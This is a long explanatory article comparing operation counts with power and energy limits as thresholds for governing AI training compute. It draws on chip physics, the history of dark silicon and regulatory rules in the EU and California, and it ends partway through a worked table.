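# Power and energy limits versus operation counts as measures for governing AI computing

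## Operations, watts, joules and the thresholds built on them

Operation counts and power limits are two ways of measuring the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI). Training an AI model means using computers to adjust its internal numbers repeatedly against a large body of data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and models trained with more arithmetic have tended to be more capable. Lawmakers who want early notice of "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time, have therefore sought a dividing line based on the amount of arithmetic. The arithmetic also uses electricity, which turns into heat, and an engineer can measure both without opening the machine. A government could therefore regulate by the number of operations, or by the watts and joules used to perform them. The dispute is over which figure is easier for an inspector to check,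 and which is harder for a company or rival state to manipulate.

Rules for frontier AI currently base their thresholds on operation counts. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Energy and grid rules use power instead. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report, and the US energy regulator classifies a new customer at a single site as a "large load" at 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

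### Units of computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. A total in FLOP measures the amount of computation done, for example in training a model. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster of chips working together. People easily confuse the two because the abbreviations are so similar. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) recommended writing "FLOP" without a plural "s" for totals, to distinguish them from speeds. He also advised the European Union to write "operations" in its law, so that a threshold would still apply after a move from floating-point to integer arithmetic. "Operation count" covers both floating-point and integer operations.

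The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the chip maker NVIDIA, performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so developers use many thousands at once. NVIDIA's data sheet lists double that speed for calculations that use sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips values that are zero. Frontier training mostly does not use sparsity.

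Any such speed holds for only one numeric format, meaning the number of bits and the encoding that the chip uses for each number. FP16 takes 16 bits, FP8 takes eight, and INT8 stores an eight-bit integer. Formats with fewer bits are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data movement. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a GPU of its current Rubin generation has a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8 and 35 × 10¹⁵ in NVFP4, the company's four-bit training format. An operation count doesn't account for the format, so a four-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one, although the 32-bit one is much more work for the chip.

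No real workload sustains peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. Figures for utilization, the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, vary a good deal with the job and the method of measurement. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025), by two engineers at Meta, puts average GPU use in data centers at 30–50%, a rough figure that also reflects time when the chips sit idle or stalled. At 40% utilization, the H100's 1,600 years become 4,000.

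Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits, gives the usual formula in its *Methodology*: the chips' total peak speed in an eight-bit format, without sparsity, divided by 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI estimated that by this measure the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, amounted to 1,475,000 H100s in late 2026. The unit is convenient, but the count depends on the numeric format used. A Rubin GPU counts as almost nine H100s in FP8 but only four in FP16.

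### Units of electricity

Power is the rate at which a device draws electricity, in watts. Energy is power summed over time, in joules (one watt for one second) or watt-hours (3,600 joules). Watts, like FLOP/s, measure a rate, while joules, like FLOP, measure a total. Much of the argument about "compute versus power" compares a total, such as 10²⁶ operations, with a rate, such as 50 megawatts, and these limit different things. A cap on power limits how fast an operator can perform operations, but it doesn't limit the total unless there is also a limit on time.

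A figure in watts means little unless the reader knows where along the power supply it applies. For the chip, makers state a thermal design power (TDP), the heat that the cooling must be able to remove in sustained use. The H100 has a TDP of up to 700 watts, and NVIDIA gives a maximum power of up to 1,200 watts per chip for the later Blackwell generation. NVIDIA sets both figures as ceilings, and a chip draws less while waiting for data.

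IT power is the total power drawn by the computing equipment, including the chips and the processors, memory, network switches and storage around them, but excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of IT power. The European reporting rule uses a related figure, "installed information technology power demand", which is the sum of the nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. Because this figure is based on equipment ratings, it stays the same whether the machines are busy or idle.

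Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for the energy used by the rest of the building. It is total facility energy divided by the energy that the computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.5 means half a joule of overhead for every joule of computing. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average of 1.09 across the company's data centers in 2025. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52, or 1.36 if larger sites get proportionally more weight. A low PUE is evidence only of good cooling, because the electricity that idle servers use also counts as computing energy.

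Epoch AI calculates from the specifications of a Blackwell server that total IT power is 1.74 times the power of the AI chips alone. For large cloud companies, it assumes that the whole facility needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak. A 1,200-watt chip then accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power and 2.5 kilowatts at the site boundary, so a one-megawatt limit would allow about twice as many chips if it covered only chip power as it would if it covered the whole site. Epoch AI also finds that a site's average consumption is typically 60–80% of what it could draw.

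### From energy to operations

The link between the two families of units is a short piece of physics. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write it as

P = r × F + P₀

where P is the power draw, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation in joules, and P₀ is the overhead that the equipment draws regardless of the arithmetic, such as idle draw and cooling. Summing both sides over a period turns the rates into totals: E = r × C + E₀, where E is the energy over the period, C the number of operations, E₀ the overhead energy, and r is now an average over all the operations. Solving for C gives (E − E₀) ÷ r. Put in words:

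**operations = energy ÷ energy per operation**

One can subtract the overhead first, as in the formula, or leave it in the energy figure and spread it over the operations, which raises the apparent energy per operation. Either method works as long as the two figures on the right-hand side of the formula refer to the same point in the electricity supply.

This algebra is correct, but an electricity meter measures only the energy. The energy per operation depends on the numeric format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, none of which the meter records. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt installation with about 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs. At full draw it uses 2,400 megawatt-hours, or 8.64 × 10¹² joules, in a day. At peak speed in FP16, each operation takes about 0.63 trillionths of a joule, so the day's energy corresponds to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At peak speed in NVFP4, each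 operation takes about 0.07 trillionths of a joule, and the same energy corresponds to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's threshold lies between the two. These figures are approximate, because real runs fall short of peak speed and their power draw varies with the format, but the meter reading alone would not show whether the day's work had crossed the threshold. The main technical question about using power to measure computation is how precisely someone could estimate the energy per operation by other means.

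### Models, chips and facilities

A rule has to attach to something, and the choice of unit follows largely from the choice of object.

For a rule that applies to a model, the natural measure is the total number of operations used to train it. Training can last months and take place at several sites, and developers return to a model after the first run. California's count, Orrick notes, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt a model or reward it for good answers). Operations from all these stages can be added together. Joules can too, but a developer who trained the same model on older chips would report more of them. Power is unsuitable because a finished model has no wattage.

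Limits on chips are best set as rates. A chip's specification gives its peak speed in each number format and its maximum power, so a regulator can check both before the chip is sold. The total number of operations a chip performs depends on how much its user later runs it.

Megawatts make most sense as a measure of facilities, because power lines, transformers and cooling plant are built into the site and its capacity changes slowly. The work run there can change daily. Even when Epoch AI has a good estimate of a data center's power, it often cannot find out which company uses the site, or what share of it. The alternative measure for a facility is its speed in operations per second. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, had both a threshold of total operations for models and a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain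 speed, as Heim points out.

Power and computing speed can rank the same data centers differently. In Epoch AI's list, Amazon's New Carlisle data center has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle would therefore count as the larger site under a facility rule set in watts, and Abilene under one set in FLOP/s.

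A unit that suits one object is harder to use for measuring another. For example, to estimate the size of one model's training run from a facility's electricity bill, an inspector needs the energy per operation, the dates of the run, and the share of the site used for it.

### Domestic reporting and agreements between rivals

How good a measurement has to be depends on who reports to whom. In domestic regulation most companies comply, if only because a regulator can demand records and impose fines. The EU's AI Act works this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the provider estimates its own total from its GPU use or the model's architecture, keeps a record of the method, stays within a 30% margin of error, and notifies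 the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold.

That margin is wide enough to cover good-faith disagreement about what to count. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish the operations the hardware executes from those the algorithm strictly requires. The two counts can differ because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later, which adds roughly 5–20% more computation, according to Makin and Maliakkal. A cheap method that every company applies in the same way is more useful to a domestic regulator than a very exact one.

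In an agreement between rival states, each party has to assume that the other may cheat, and neither can subpoena the other's engineers. Kimpson and colleagues use "verification" to mean an outside party establishing what a monitored operator is doing, and they argue that verification methods must withstand operators' attempts to subvert them. In what follows, the operator is the party that runs the computers and the verifier is the party that checks its reports. With a 30% margin of error, the errors in domestic filings probably run in both directions, but under a treaty a dishonest operator could exploit the whole margin.

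### Verifiability and robustness to gaming

Two tests apply to every measure in both settings, and both are based on Heim's list of the features that make training compute useful to regulators.

A figure is **verifiable** if an outsider can check it, and any claim of verifiability should state the check's error and cost. Outsiders can estimate the power of large data centers fairly well. Epoch AI estimates IT power without the operator's help, largely from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and reckons that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outsiders are less able to check the total number of operations used to train a model. Researchers used to publish these counts, but Heim notes that this has become less common, so recent figures for leading models are estimates. He argues that the totals can be verified externally, largely because cloud companies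 could confirm a customer's total usage without seeing the model. That helps much less when the data center belongs to the developer or to the state under inspection.

A measure is **robust to gaming** if nobody can lower it without also lowering the thing of concern. Heim argues that training compute is robust in this sense because, with the same architecture and algorithm, less computation produces a weaker model. He concedes that better algorithms can reach the same capability with fewer operations. The AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that might justify changing its threshold. Heim calls this somewhat misplaced, because efficient hardware makes 10²⁵ operations cheaper without changing what they can produce. His objection would not apply to a threshold in joules, since every improvement in chip efficiency would let a developer do more training under the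 same limit.

The answer also depends on whether a regulator is worried about the capability of a single model, how quickly a state could train the next one, or how many copies of a model a company can run at once. Site power is a poor guide to the capability of any one model, but it is fairly directly related to the number of copies, at least while the chips stay the same.

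## How power became the limit on chips, and what dark silicon showed

Heat has been the main reason for changes in chip design since about 2005. Until then, designers made processors faster mostly by raising the clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second. Then chips became too hot for clock speeds to keep rising, a limit engineers call the power wall, and designers had to find other ways to get more computation from the same electricity. Their response is useful evidence for regulators of how computing develops under a power limit, although this limit came from the cost of cooling and nobody had a reason to hide anything.

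### The switching-power law

A processor consists mostly of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires between them. Whenever a wire changes from 0 to 1 or back, electric charge moves and some energy turns into heat. The power that this takes is

P = αCV²f

where V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the wires and transistors hold at a given voltage, and the activity factor α describes how often the wires change value.

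Dividing both sides by f leaves αCV², the energy of one clock step. This energy doesn't depend on frequency, so running a chip more slowly lowers its power but doesn't by itself save energy on each operation. Lowering the voltage reduces both. Voltage and frequency usually change together, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency. Muralidhar, Borovica-Gajic and Buyya (2022), in *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, note that changing voltage and frequency together has a cubic effect on power. For example, a processor at 80% of its original voltage and frequency needs about 51% of the power (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Two of them can do 1.6 times the original work for almost the same power, if the work divides evenly between them.

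The formula leaves out leakage, the current that passes through a transistor even when it is off. Muralidhar and colleagues put leakage at 20–40% of a microprocessor's power budget. Leakage continues whether or not the chip is doing arithmetic, so an inspector would have to subtract it, along with the rest of the fixed overhead, before converting energy into operations.

### One generation of Dennard scaling

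In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter, by reducing the supply voltage in the same proportion as the transistors' dimensions. According to González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, a typical generation took two years and cut the dimensions by 30%, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area. The table shows one such generation, in rounded figures, beside the same shrinkage at constant voltage.

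| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 |
| Energy of each switching event | × 0.34 | × 0.7 |

In the middle column, each transistor needs about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 is about 0.48). The chip has twice as many transistors, so its total power and its power per square millimeter stay the same. The transistors also switch 1.4 times as fast. Taylor's lecture slides, *Is Dark Silicon Useful?* (2012), multiply these two gains to get 2.8 times the computing capability at constant power. If a government had capped the wattage of computers in those years, the computation allowed under the cap could have almost tripled every two years.

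Designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard had prescribed and lowered voltages more slowly, so power density grew exponentially from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016, *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*). González puts the fall in voltage at about 15% per generation and the growth in microprocessor power at roughly 100-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. The formula gives a similar result. A 15% cut leaves V² at 0.72 of its previous value instead of the prescribed 0.49, so a chip of constant size draws nearly 50% more power each generation, or almost 50 times as much after ten generations. Faster clocks would account for much of the remaining growth.

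### Why clock speeds stalled

Leakage kept voltage from falling further. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay well above it for the chip to run fast. Lowering the supply therefore means lowering the threshold, and leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. In earlier generations leakage had been too small to matter. *Conservation Cores* (Venkatesh, Sampson and colleagues, 2010) dates the change to the move from the 130-nanometer generation to the 90-nanometer generation. (Each generation is named after a length in nanometers, and smaller is newer.) From then on the right-hand column of the table applied, and a chip that used all its transistors at full speed would need twice the power of its predecessor.

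The industry had not planned for this. Taylor recalls that at a leading conference in 2002, research teams from several chip makers all concluded that future processors should split each instruction into many more short stages, up to 50 or 60, so that the clock could run faster. The industry's technology roadmap at first predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometer generation, but actual chips ran at 3–4 GHz, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). Intel canceled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* (Lu, 2017) puts the typical clock speed at 6 MHz in 1982 and 3 GHz in 2005, a 500-fold increase. It stayed roughly at that level afterward.

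Stanford's Mark Horowitz put the practical power limit for desktops and servers at about 100 watts in a 2014 keynote, reported in Lipsky (2014), *ISSCC Keynote*. Taylor says that removing more heat from a desktop was possible only at great expense, so buyers with enough money could raise the limit.

González reports that processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and by about 22% a year afterwards, and attributes part of the slowdown to architects running out of good ways to overlap the instructions of a single program. Makers responded to this and to the power limit by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip and running each at a moderate speed. The example of the two processors at 80% speed shows why this saves energy, provided the software has enough work to divide among the cores.

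### The dark silicon studies

Researchers soon asked whether multicore chips would have enough power to run all their cores if transistor counts kept doubling and the power budget didn't grow. They began to use the term "dark silicon" for the part of a chip that has to stay off or run slowly because running all of it at full speed would exceed the heat limit.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured the problem by designing a simple circuit, a 64-bit adder with storage for its inputs and outputs, using commercial design software and component libraries. They calculated how much power a 300 mm² chip filled with these adders would need if they all ran at top speed. At 90 nanometers the chip would need 455 watts, so a power budget of 80 watts could run 17.6% of it. At 45 nanometers it would need 1,225 watts, and the usable share fell to 6.5%. For 32 nanometers they extrapolated from the industry roadmap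 and got 2,401 watts and 3.3%. They called this the utilization wall and expected the usable share to keep falling by almost half with each generation.

These percentages exaggerate how much of a real processor would be dark. A large part of a normal chip is memory, which switches much less often than an adder. The adders also ran at 5.2 GHz in the 45-nanometer design and 7.3 GHz in the 32-nanometer one, well above the speeds of commercial chips. Pedram and colleagues calculate that if clock speed stays constant, power still grows, but by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2. A designer who accepts a constant clock speed can therefore keep far more of the chip in use.

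Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, tried to forecast what multicore chips would deliver to users. They combined three models:

- For transistors, they used the industry roadmap's projections from 45 down to 8 nanometers, and a more conservative set from the engineer Shekhar Borkar.
- For single cores, they collected data on 152 real processors and used the best of the 45-nanometer designs to work out the least power and area needed for a given speed.
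- For whole chips, they modeled processors with a few powerful cores and others with many simple ones like a GPU's, in several arrangements, running 12 benchmark programs chosen for being highly parallel.

The chip in the model had 125 watts and 111 mm² for its cores, the same as a four-core Intel processor of the time. The model added cores one by one until the chip ran out of area or power, or until more cores no longer increased speed, and counted the leftover area as dark. Under the roadmap's projections, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometers and more than half at 8 nanometers. Average speed would increase by a factor of 7.9 over five generations, compared with 32 if it doubled every generation. Under Borkar's projections, which the authors thought more realistic, it would increase by a factor of 3.7.

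### The critics, and how the forecasts turned out

Lu, then at the AI company NovuMind, objected that this study had confused a physical limit of semiconductors with Amdahl's law, and had declared the death of parallel computing too early. Amdahl's law concerns software. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on N cores and the rest has to run on one, the program speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

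If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel, 64 cores make it about 15 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. This would hold even if electricity and cooling were free.

The objection is partly right. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget as far as 500 watts, eight of the 12 benchmarks still gained no more than tenfold because they didn't have enough parallel work. Only the other four were parallel enough for power to be the limit. The researchers ran this test to separate the two causes, so "confused" is too strong a word. But their headline figures for dark silicon combine both causes, and in the abstract they attribute the whole effect to power.

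The distinction matters for AI because training a neural network involves a lot of parallel work. The nearest case in the study is ray tracing, a way of rendering images that also splits into many independent calculations. Its best design at 8 nanometers had 4,864 cores, and only 8% of the chip was dark. So the forecast that more than half of a chip would be dark applied to ordinary software. On a highly parallel job, nearly the whole chip can run at once, and its speed then depends on the power budget and the energy per operation.

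Other engineers doubted that anyone would build a half-dark chip. Within months of the forecast, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) took the position in their title, *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. In *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a later version of the forecast study, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013) replied that they weren't recommending such designs and thought smaller chips more likely.

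The forecasts did fairly well for general-purpose processors. Lu wrote that by 2017 the expected race to double the number of cores had not happened, because makers could not power them. The 2013 version of the forecast predicted that performance would grow 14% to 23% a year. A chart by the computer scientists David Patterson and John Hennessy, as described by the chip-design software company Cadence, shows performance growing 23% a year after Dennard scaling ended and 12% a year later on. The match is rough because the chart and the forecast used different programs.

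The broader warning was wrong. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought that shrinking transistors might stop being worth the money within three to five years, and Markov expected in 2014 that 99% of a chip would soon be dark. Manufacturers instead kept shrinking transistors and reached the 4-nanometer process used for NVIDIA's H100. The forecasts assumed a constant power budget, but the budget for AI chips grew. The H100's 700 watts and the 1,200 watts of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation are about six and ten times what the 2011 study allowed its cores. Buyers were willing to pay for the cooling, and designers also found ways to do much more computation with each joule.

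### Taylor's four responses

Taylor gives the example of a four-core chip running at 1.8 GHz. After transistors shrink for two generations, 16 cores fit in the same area, but each switching event takes half the original energy instead of the eighth that Dennard's rule would have given. With the same power, the designer can run four cores at 3.6 GHz and leave 12 dark, run eight at 1.8 GHz, or run all 16 at 0.9 GHz. Every option gives twice the original number of steps per second. Unless the designer also changes the voltage, total speed depends only on the power budget and the energy per step, not on how many cores are running.

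He sorts the industry's options into four groups. One is to **shrink** the chip by leaving out transistors that would stay dark. This saves little money, because a processor that sells for $200 might contain only $10 of silicon, and it does little for performance.

Another option is to **dim** the chip, either by running many cores slowly or by running fast only in short bursts. Running slowly can save much energy if the voltage also falls. According to Markov, circuits operating near or below their threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy, but are much slower. Bursts work because a chip takes time to heat up. Intel's "turbo" feature lets a cool processor briefly exceed its long-term power limit, and Taylor mentions a phone processor that could hold its top speed for at most ten seconds.

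Designers can also fill the spare area with specialized circuits, each very efficient at one kind of job, and switch on only those in use. This approach made economic sense because transistors had become cheap compared with the energy to run them. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) observed that the cost of each function on a chip had been falling faster than the power it used.

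Taylor's last option is a **deus ex machina**, a new kind of device to replace the standard transistor. In 2012 he listed several candidates, including tiny mechanical relays, but thought none was ready. He also thought that improvements to the existing transistor bring a one-time gain without solving the leakage problem.

### Energy per operation and the move to specialized chips

Specialized circuits save so much energy because a general-purpose processor uses little of its energy for arithmetic. In *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) argued that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would need specialized computing engines. Engineers still cite his energy figures for 45-nanometer chips. The table gives them in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), as *Binarized Neural Networks*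 (2016) and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reproduce them.

| Step | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Adding two small integers | 0.03 |
| Adding two floating-point numbers | 0.4–0.9 |
| Multiplying two floating-point numbers | 1.1–3.7 |
| Fetching data from memory on the chip (cache) | 10–100 |
| Fetching 64 bits from separate memory chips (DRAM) | 1,300–2,600 |

For each kind of floating-point arithmetic, the lower figure is for 16-bit numbers and the higher one is for 32-bit numbers. A fetch from DRAM takes roughly 350 to 700 times as much energy as a 32-bit floating-point multiplication. The gap has since widened, at least for standard DDR memory. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, the energy used by a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 pJ at 45 nanometers to 1.31 pJ at 7 nanometers, while the energy used by a memory access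 stayed at about 1,300 pJ.

The table also shows that operations on narrower numbers take less energy. *FPnew* (2020), which describes an open-source arithmetic unit, covers more widths. A combined multiplication and addition takes 26.7 pJ with 64-bit numbers and 65% less with 32-bit ones. The energy roughly halves at 16 bits and again at eight, so the eight-bit operation takes about a tenth of the energy of the 64-bit one.

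Handling instructions is the other large use of energy. In the simple processor that Taylor uses as a baseline, an average instruction takes 91 pJ, and 42% of that goes to fetching and decoding it. A circuit built for one piece of code doesn't need to do this. Taylor's group designed such circuits automatically from existing programs, and the circuits used only 8 pJ for the same work. Venkatesh and colleagues, reporting on the same project, found that energy use fell by a factor of up to 16 for individual functions but at most 2.1 for complete applications, because the rest of each program still ran on the ordinary processor.

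Custom chips designed for a single job are more energy-efficient still. Hardavellas (2012) cites measurements in which multicore processors used 157 to 707 times as much energy as custom hardware. Pedram and colleagues give a range of 10 to 1,000 times for specialized accelerators, but they warn that memory accounts for well over half of a typical system's power. Even an arithmetic unit that used no energy would therefore less than double the system's efficiency if it had to fetch data as often as before. Only programs that use each piece of data many times once it is on the chip can achieve the large gains.

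Matrix multiplication is such a program, and it makes up most of the work in training a neural network. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, but the matrices contain only 2n² numbers, so each number is used in n multiplications. Pedram and colleagues show how much reusing numbers after loading them can reduce fetches from DRAM. A naive program rereads one matrix from DRAM for every row of the result, taking about n³ fetches. A better one loads blocks of b by b numbers and finishes with each block before loading the next, taking about 2n³ ÷ b fetches.

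In their figures for 64-bit numbers, a multiplication and an addition together take 25 pJ, and a DRAM fetch takes 2,560 pJ. The naive program therefore uses about 2,585 pJ for each multiplication and addition. Using blocks of 128 by 128 cuts the DRAM share to 40 pJ and the total to about 65 pJ, excluding on-chip memory. Both programs have the same operation count, but one uses about 40 times as much energy as the other. An inspector estimating operations from energy use would need to know how well the software was written.

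GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are specialized for this kind of work, in which the basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Lu explains that a GPU has many simplified cores that share the machinery for handling instructions, which spreads the energy used by that machinery over more arithmetic. The TPU goes further, since its main part is a grid of units that can only multiply and add, each passing its data straight to the next. Such a chip would be useless for most software, but neural networks can keep nearly all of it busy.

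*Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025) estimates the energy per operation for one image-processing task on several commercial chips. An Intel server processor from 2012 used 2,071 picojoules (pJ), an NVIDIA GPU from the same year 290 pJ, and the H100, from 2022, 20 pJ. The first two chips date from the same year, so the sevenfold gap between them reflects design rather than a decade of manufacturing progress. According to *Defying Moore*, specialized chips made with an old 12-nanometer process can outperform the latest 7- and 5-nanometer technology on deep-learning tasks.

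### Peak speed, delivered work and fixed power limits

The power wall also changed what a chip's advertised speed means. Makers calculate peak speed by multiplying the operations per clock cycle by the clock frequency, which is a fair description only if the chip can run all its circuits at that frequency indefinitely. González notes that some multicore processors can't use as high a voltage with all cores active as with only one, and a lower voltage means a lower clock frequency. A processor in turbo mode also runs at a speed it can't sustain.

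AI chips are subject to the same law. When one reaches its power limit, it has to lower its voltage and frequency, so it runs below its peak speed. A chip can reach the limit sooner with some data than with others, because the activity factor α depends on how many wires change value. It is harder to say how much speed AI chips lose this way, because González's example concerns general-purpose processors, and Makin and Maliakkal's figure for average GPU use doesn't separate power limits from idle or stalled time. Separating them would take measurements of clock speed under full load.

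Even so, the peak FLOP/s figure is a weak basis for a rule about how much computing an operator is doing. A power meter at least responds to what the chips are doing at the time, since a chip that slows down or waits draws less power. This is a reason to prefer watts to FLOP/s for monitoring a chip or data center in use. It is a weaker argument against thresholds like California's, which count the operations actually used for training.

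Specialization, however, has greatly increased how much computing is possible within a fixed power limit. Suppose a regulator around 2010 had limited some class of computer to 100 watts. At 91 pJ per instruction, Taylor's baseline processor could have carried out 1.1 trillion instructions a second within that limit. The H100 at peak speed uses about 0.35 pJ for each 8-bit operation, or 280 trillion operations a second per 100 watts, more than 250 times as many. The comparison is rough, because an instruction and an 8-bit operation are different amounts of work. Smaller transistors account for little of the increase, since the energy of 32-bit arithmetic fell only about threefold between 45 and 7 nanometers. Most of it came from removing overhead and using narrower numbers, and a regulator would have had trouble predicting either from the industry's roadmap.

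## The case for counting operations

Better chips can do more computing within the same power limit, so a regulator who cares about the amount of computing has good reason to count operations directly. A developer would report the same total whichever chips it used. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculated how long two generations of NVIDIA chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations. H100s would take about 35 million chip-hours at 40% utilization in FP8. The older A100s, which can't use FP8, would take about 150 million, even at 60% utilization.

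### Capability, timing and cost

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler begin their defense of operation counts with scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the operations spent on training and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Loss falls in a regular way as operations increase, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm when misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

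Operations predict a model's loss better than its capability, and its capability better than its risk. Heim and Koessler accept this, so they want regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the required safeguards would depend on the test results. Heim compares this to the special rules for vehicles over 3.5 tons. A vehicle's weight is a rough guide to how much damage it can do, but it is easy to measure before anyone drives it.

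Other supporters want a hard ceiling. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that would prevent any training run above a set number of operations, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They rejected memory traffic and the speed of the connections between chips as too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. A ceiling needs a more reliable count than a filter does, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter has to pay for some testing, while a ceiling would stop the model altogether.

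Developers can also estimate operation counts before training begins, because they plan large runs and reserve chips for them in advance. Capability tests require a model to test, and nobody knows the number of users until after release.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 essay in Transformer, argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model. It predicts that this would put many startups out of business and catch few dangerous models that a threshold would miss. If the threshold rose slowly over time, only a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have to comply.

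The number of developers exempt from the rules depends on where the threshold is set. Clark estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $104 million and 10²⁵ about $10 million, assuming a 2024 rental price of $2 per H100-hour and adding 50% for bugs and failed runs. He predicted that the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cover far more companies than its lawmakers expected, including European ones such as Mistral. His prediction looks right so far. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months.

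The cost of reaching a fixed number of operations also falls as chips improve. If a developer could train entirely in NVIDIA's four-bit format at 40% utilization, Rubin GPUs would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 2 million chip-hours, compared with 35 million for H100s. The argument that a threshold spares startups therefore works only if regulators keep raising it.

### Two ways to produce the number

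A developer can calculate the total from the model or from the machines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each. For many large language models, the total C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. If the model reads the same text twice, the tokens count twice. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each token. Using a parameter once takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust it takes about four more.

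One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² operations

The formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, P has to be the number used per token. The formula also leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of text the model processes at once.

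The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is their utilization. The Commission applies this to a language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. It takes the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilization:

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ operations

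The Commission uses only one method for each of its examples, but the methods can be compared using this model. Dividing 6.6 × 10²³ by six times the number of parameters gives 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other language model on the Commission's list with a stated token count. The developer may have used that much text, but it is more likely that the chips ran well below 50% utilization or spent much of their time on work that the first formula leaves out. The chip-hours alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

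A training run large enough to matter for regulation might use 10,000 H100s for 15 days, in FP8 at 40% utilization, to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
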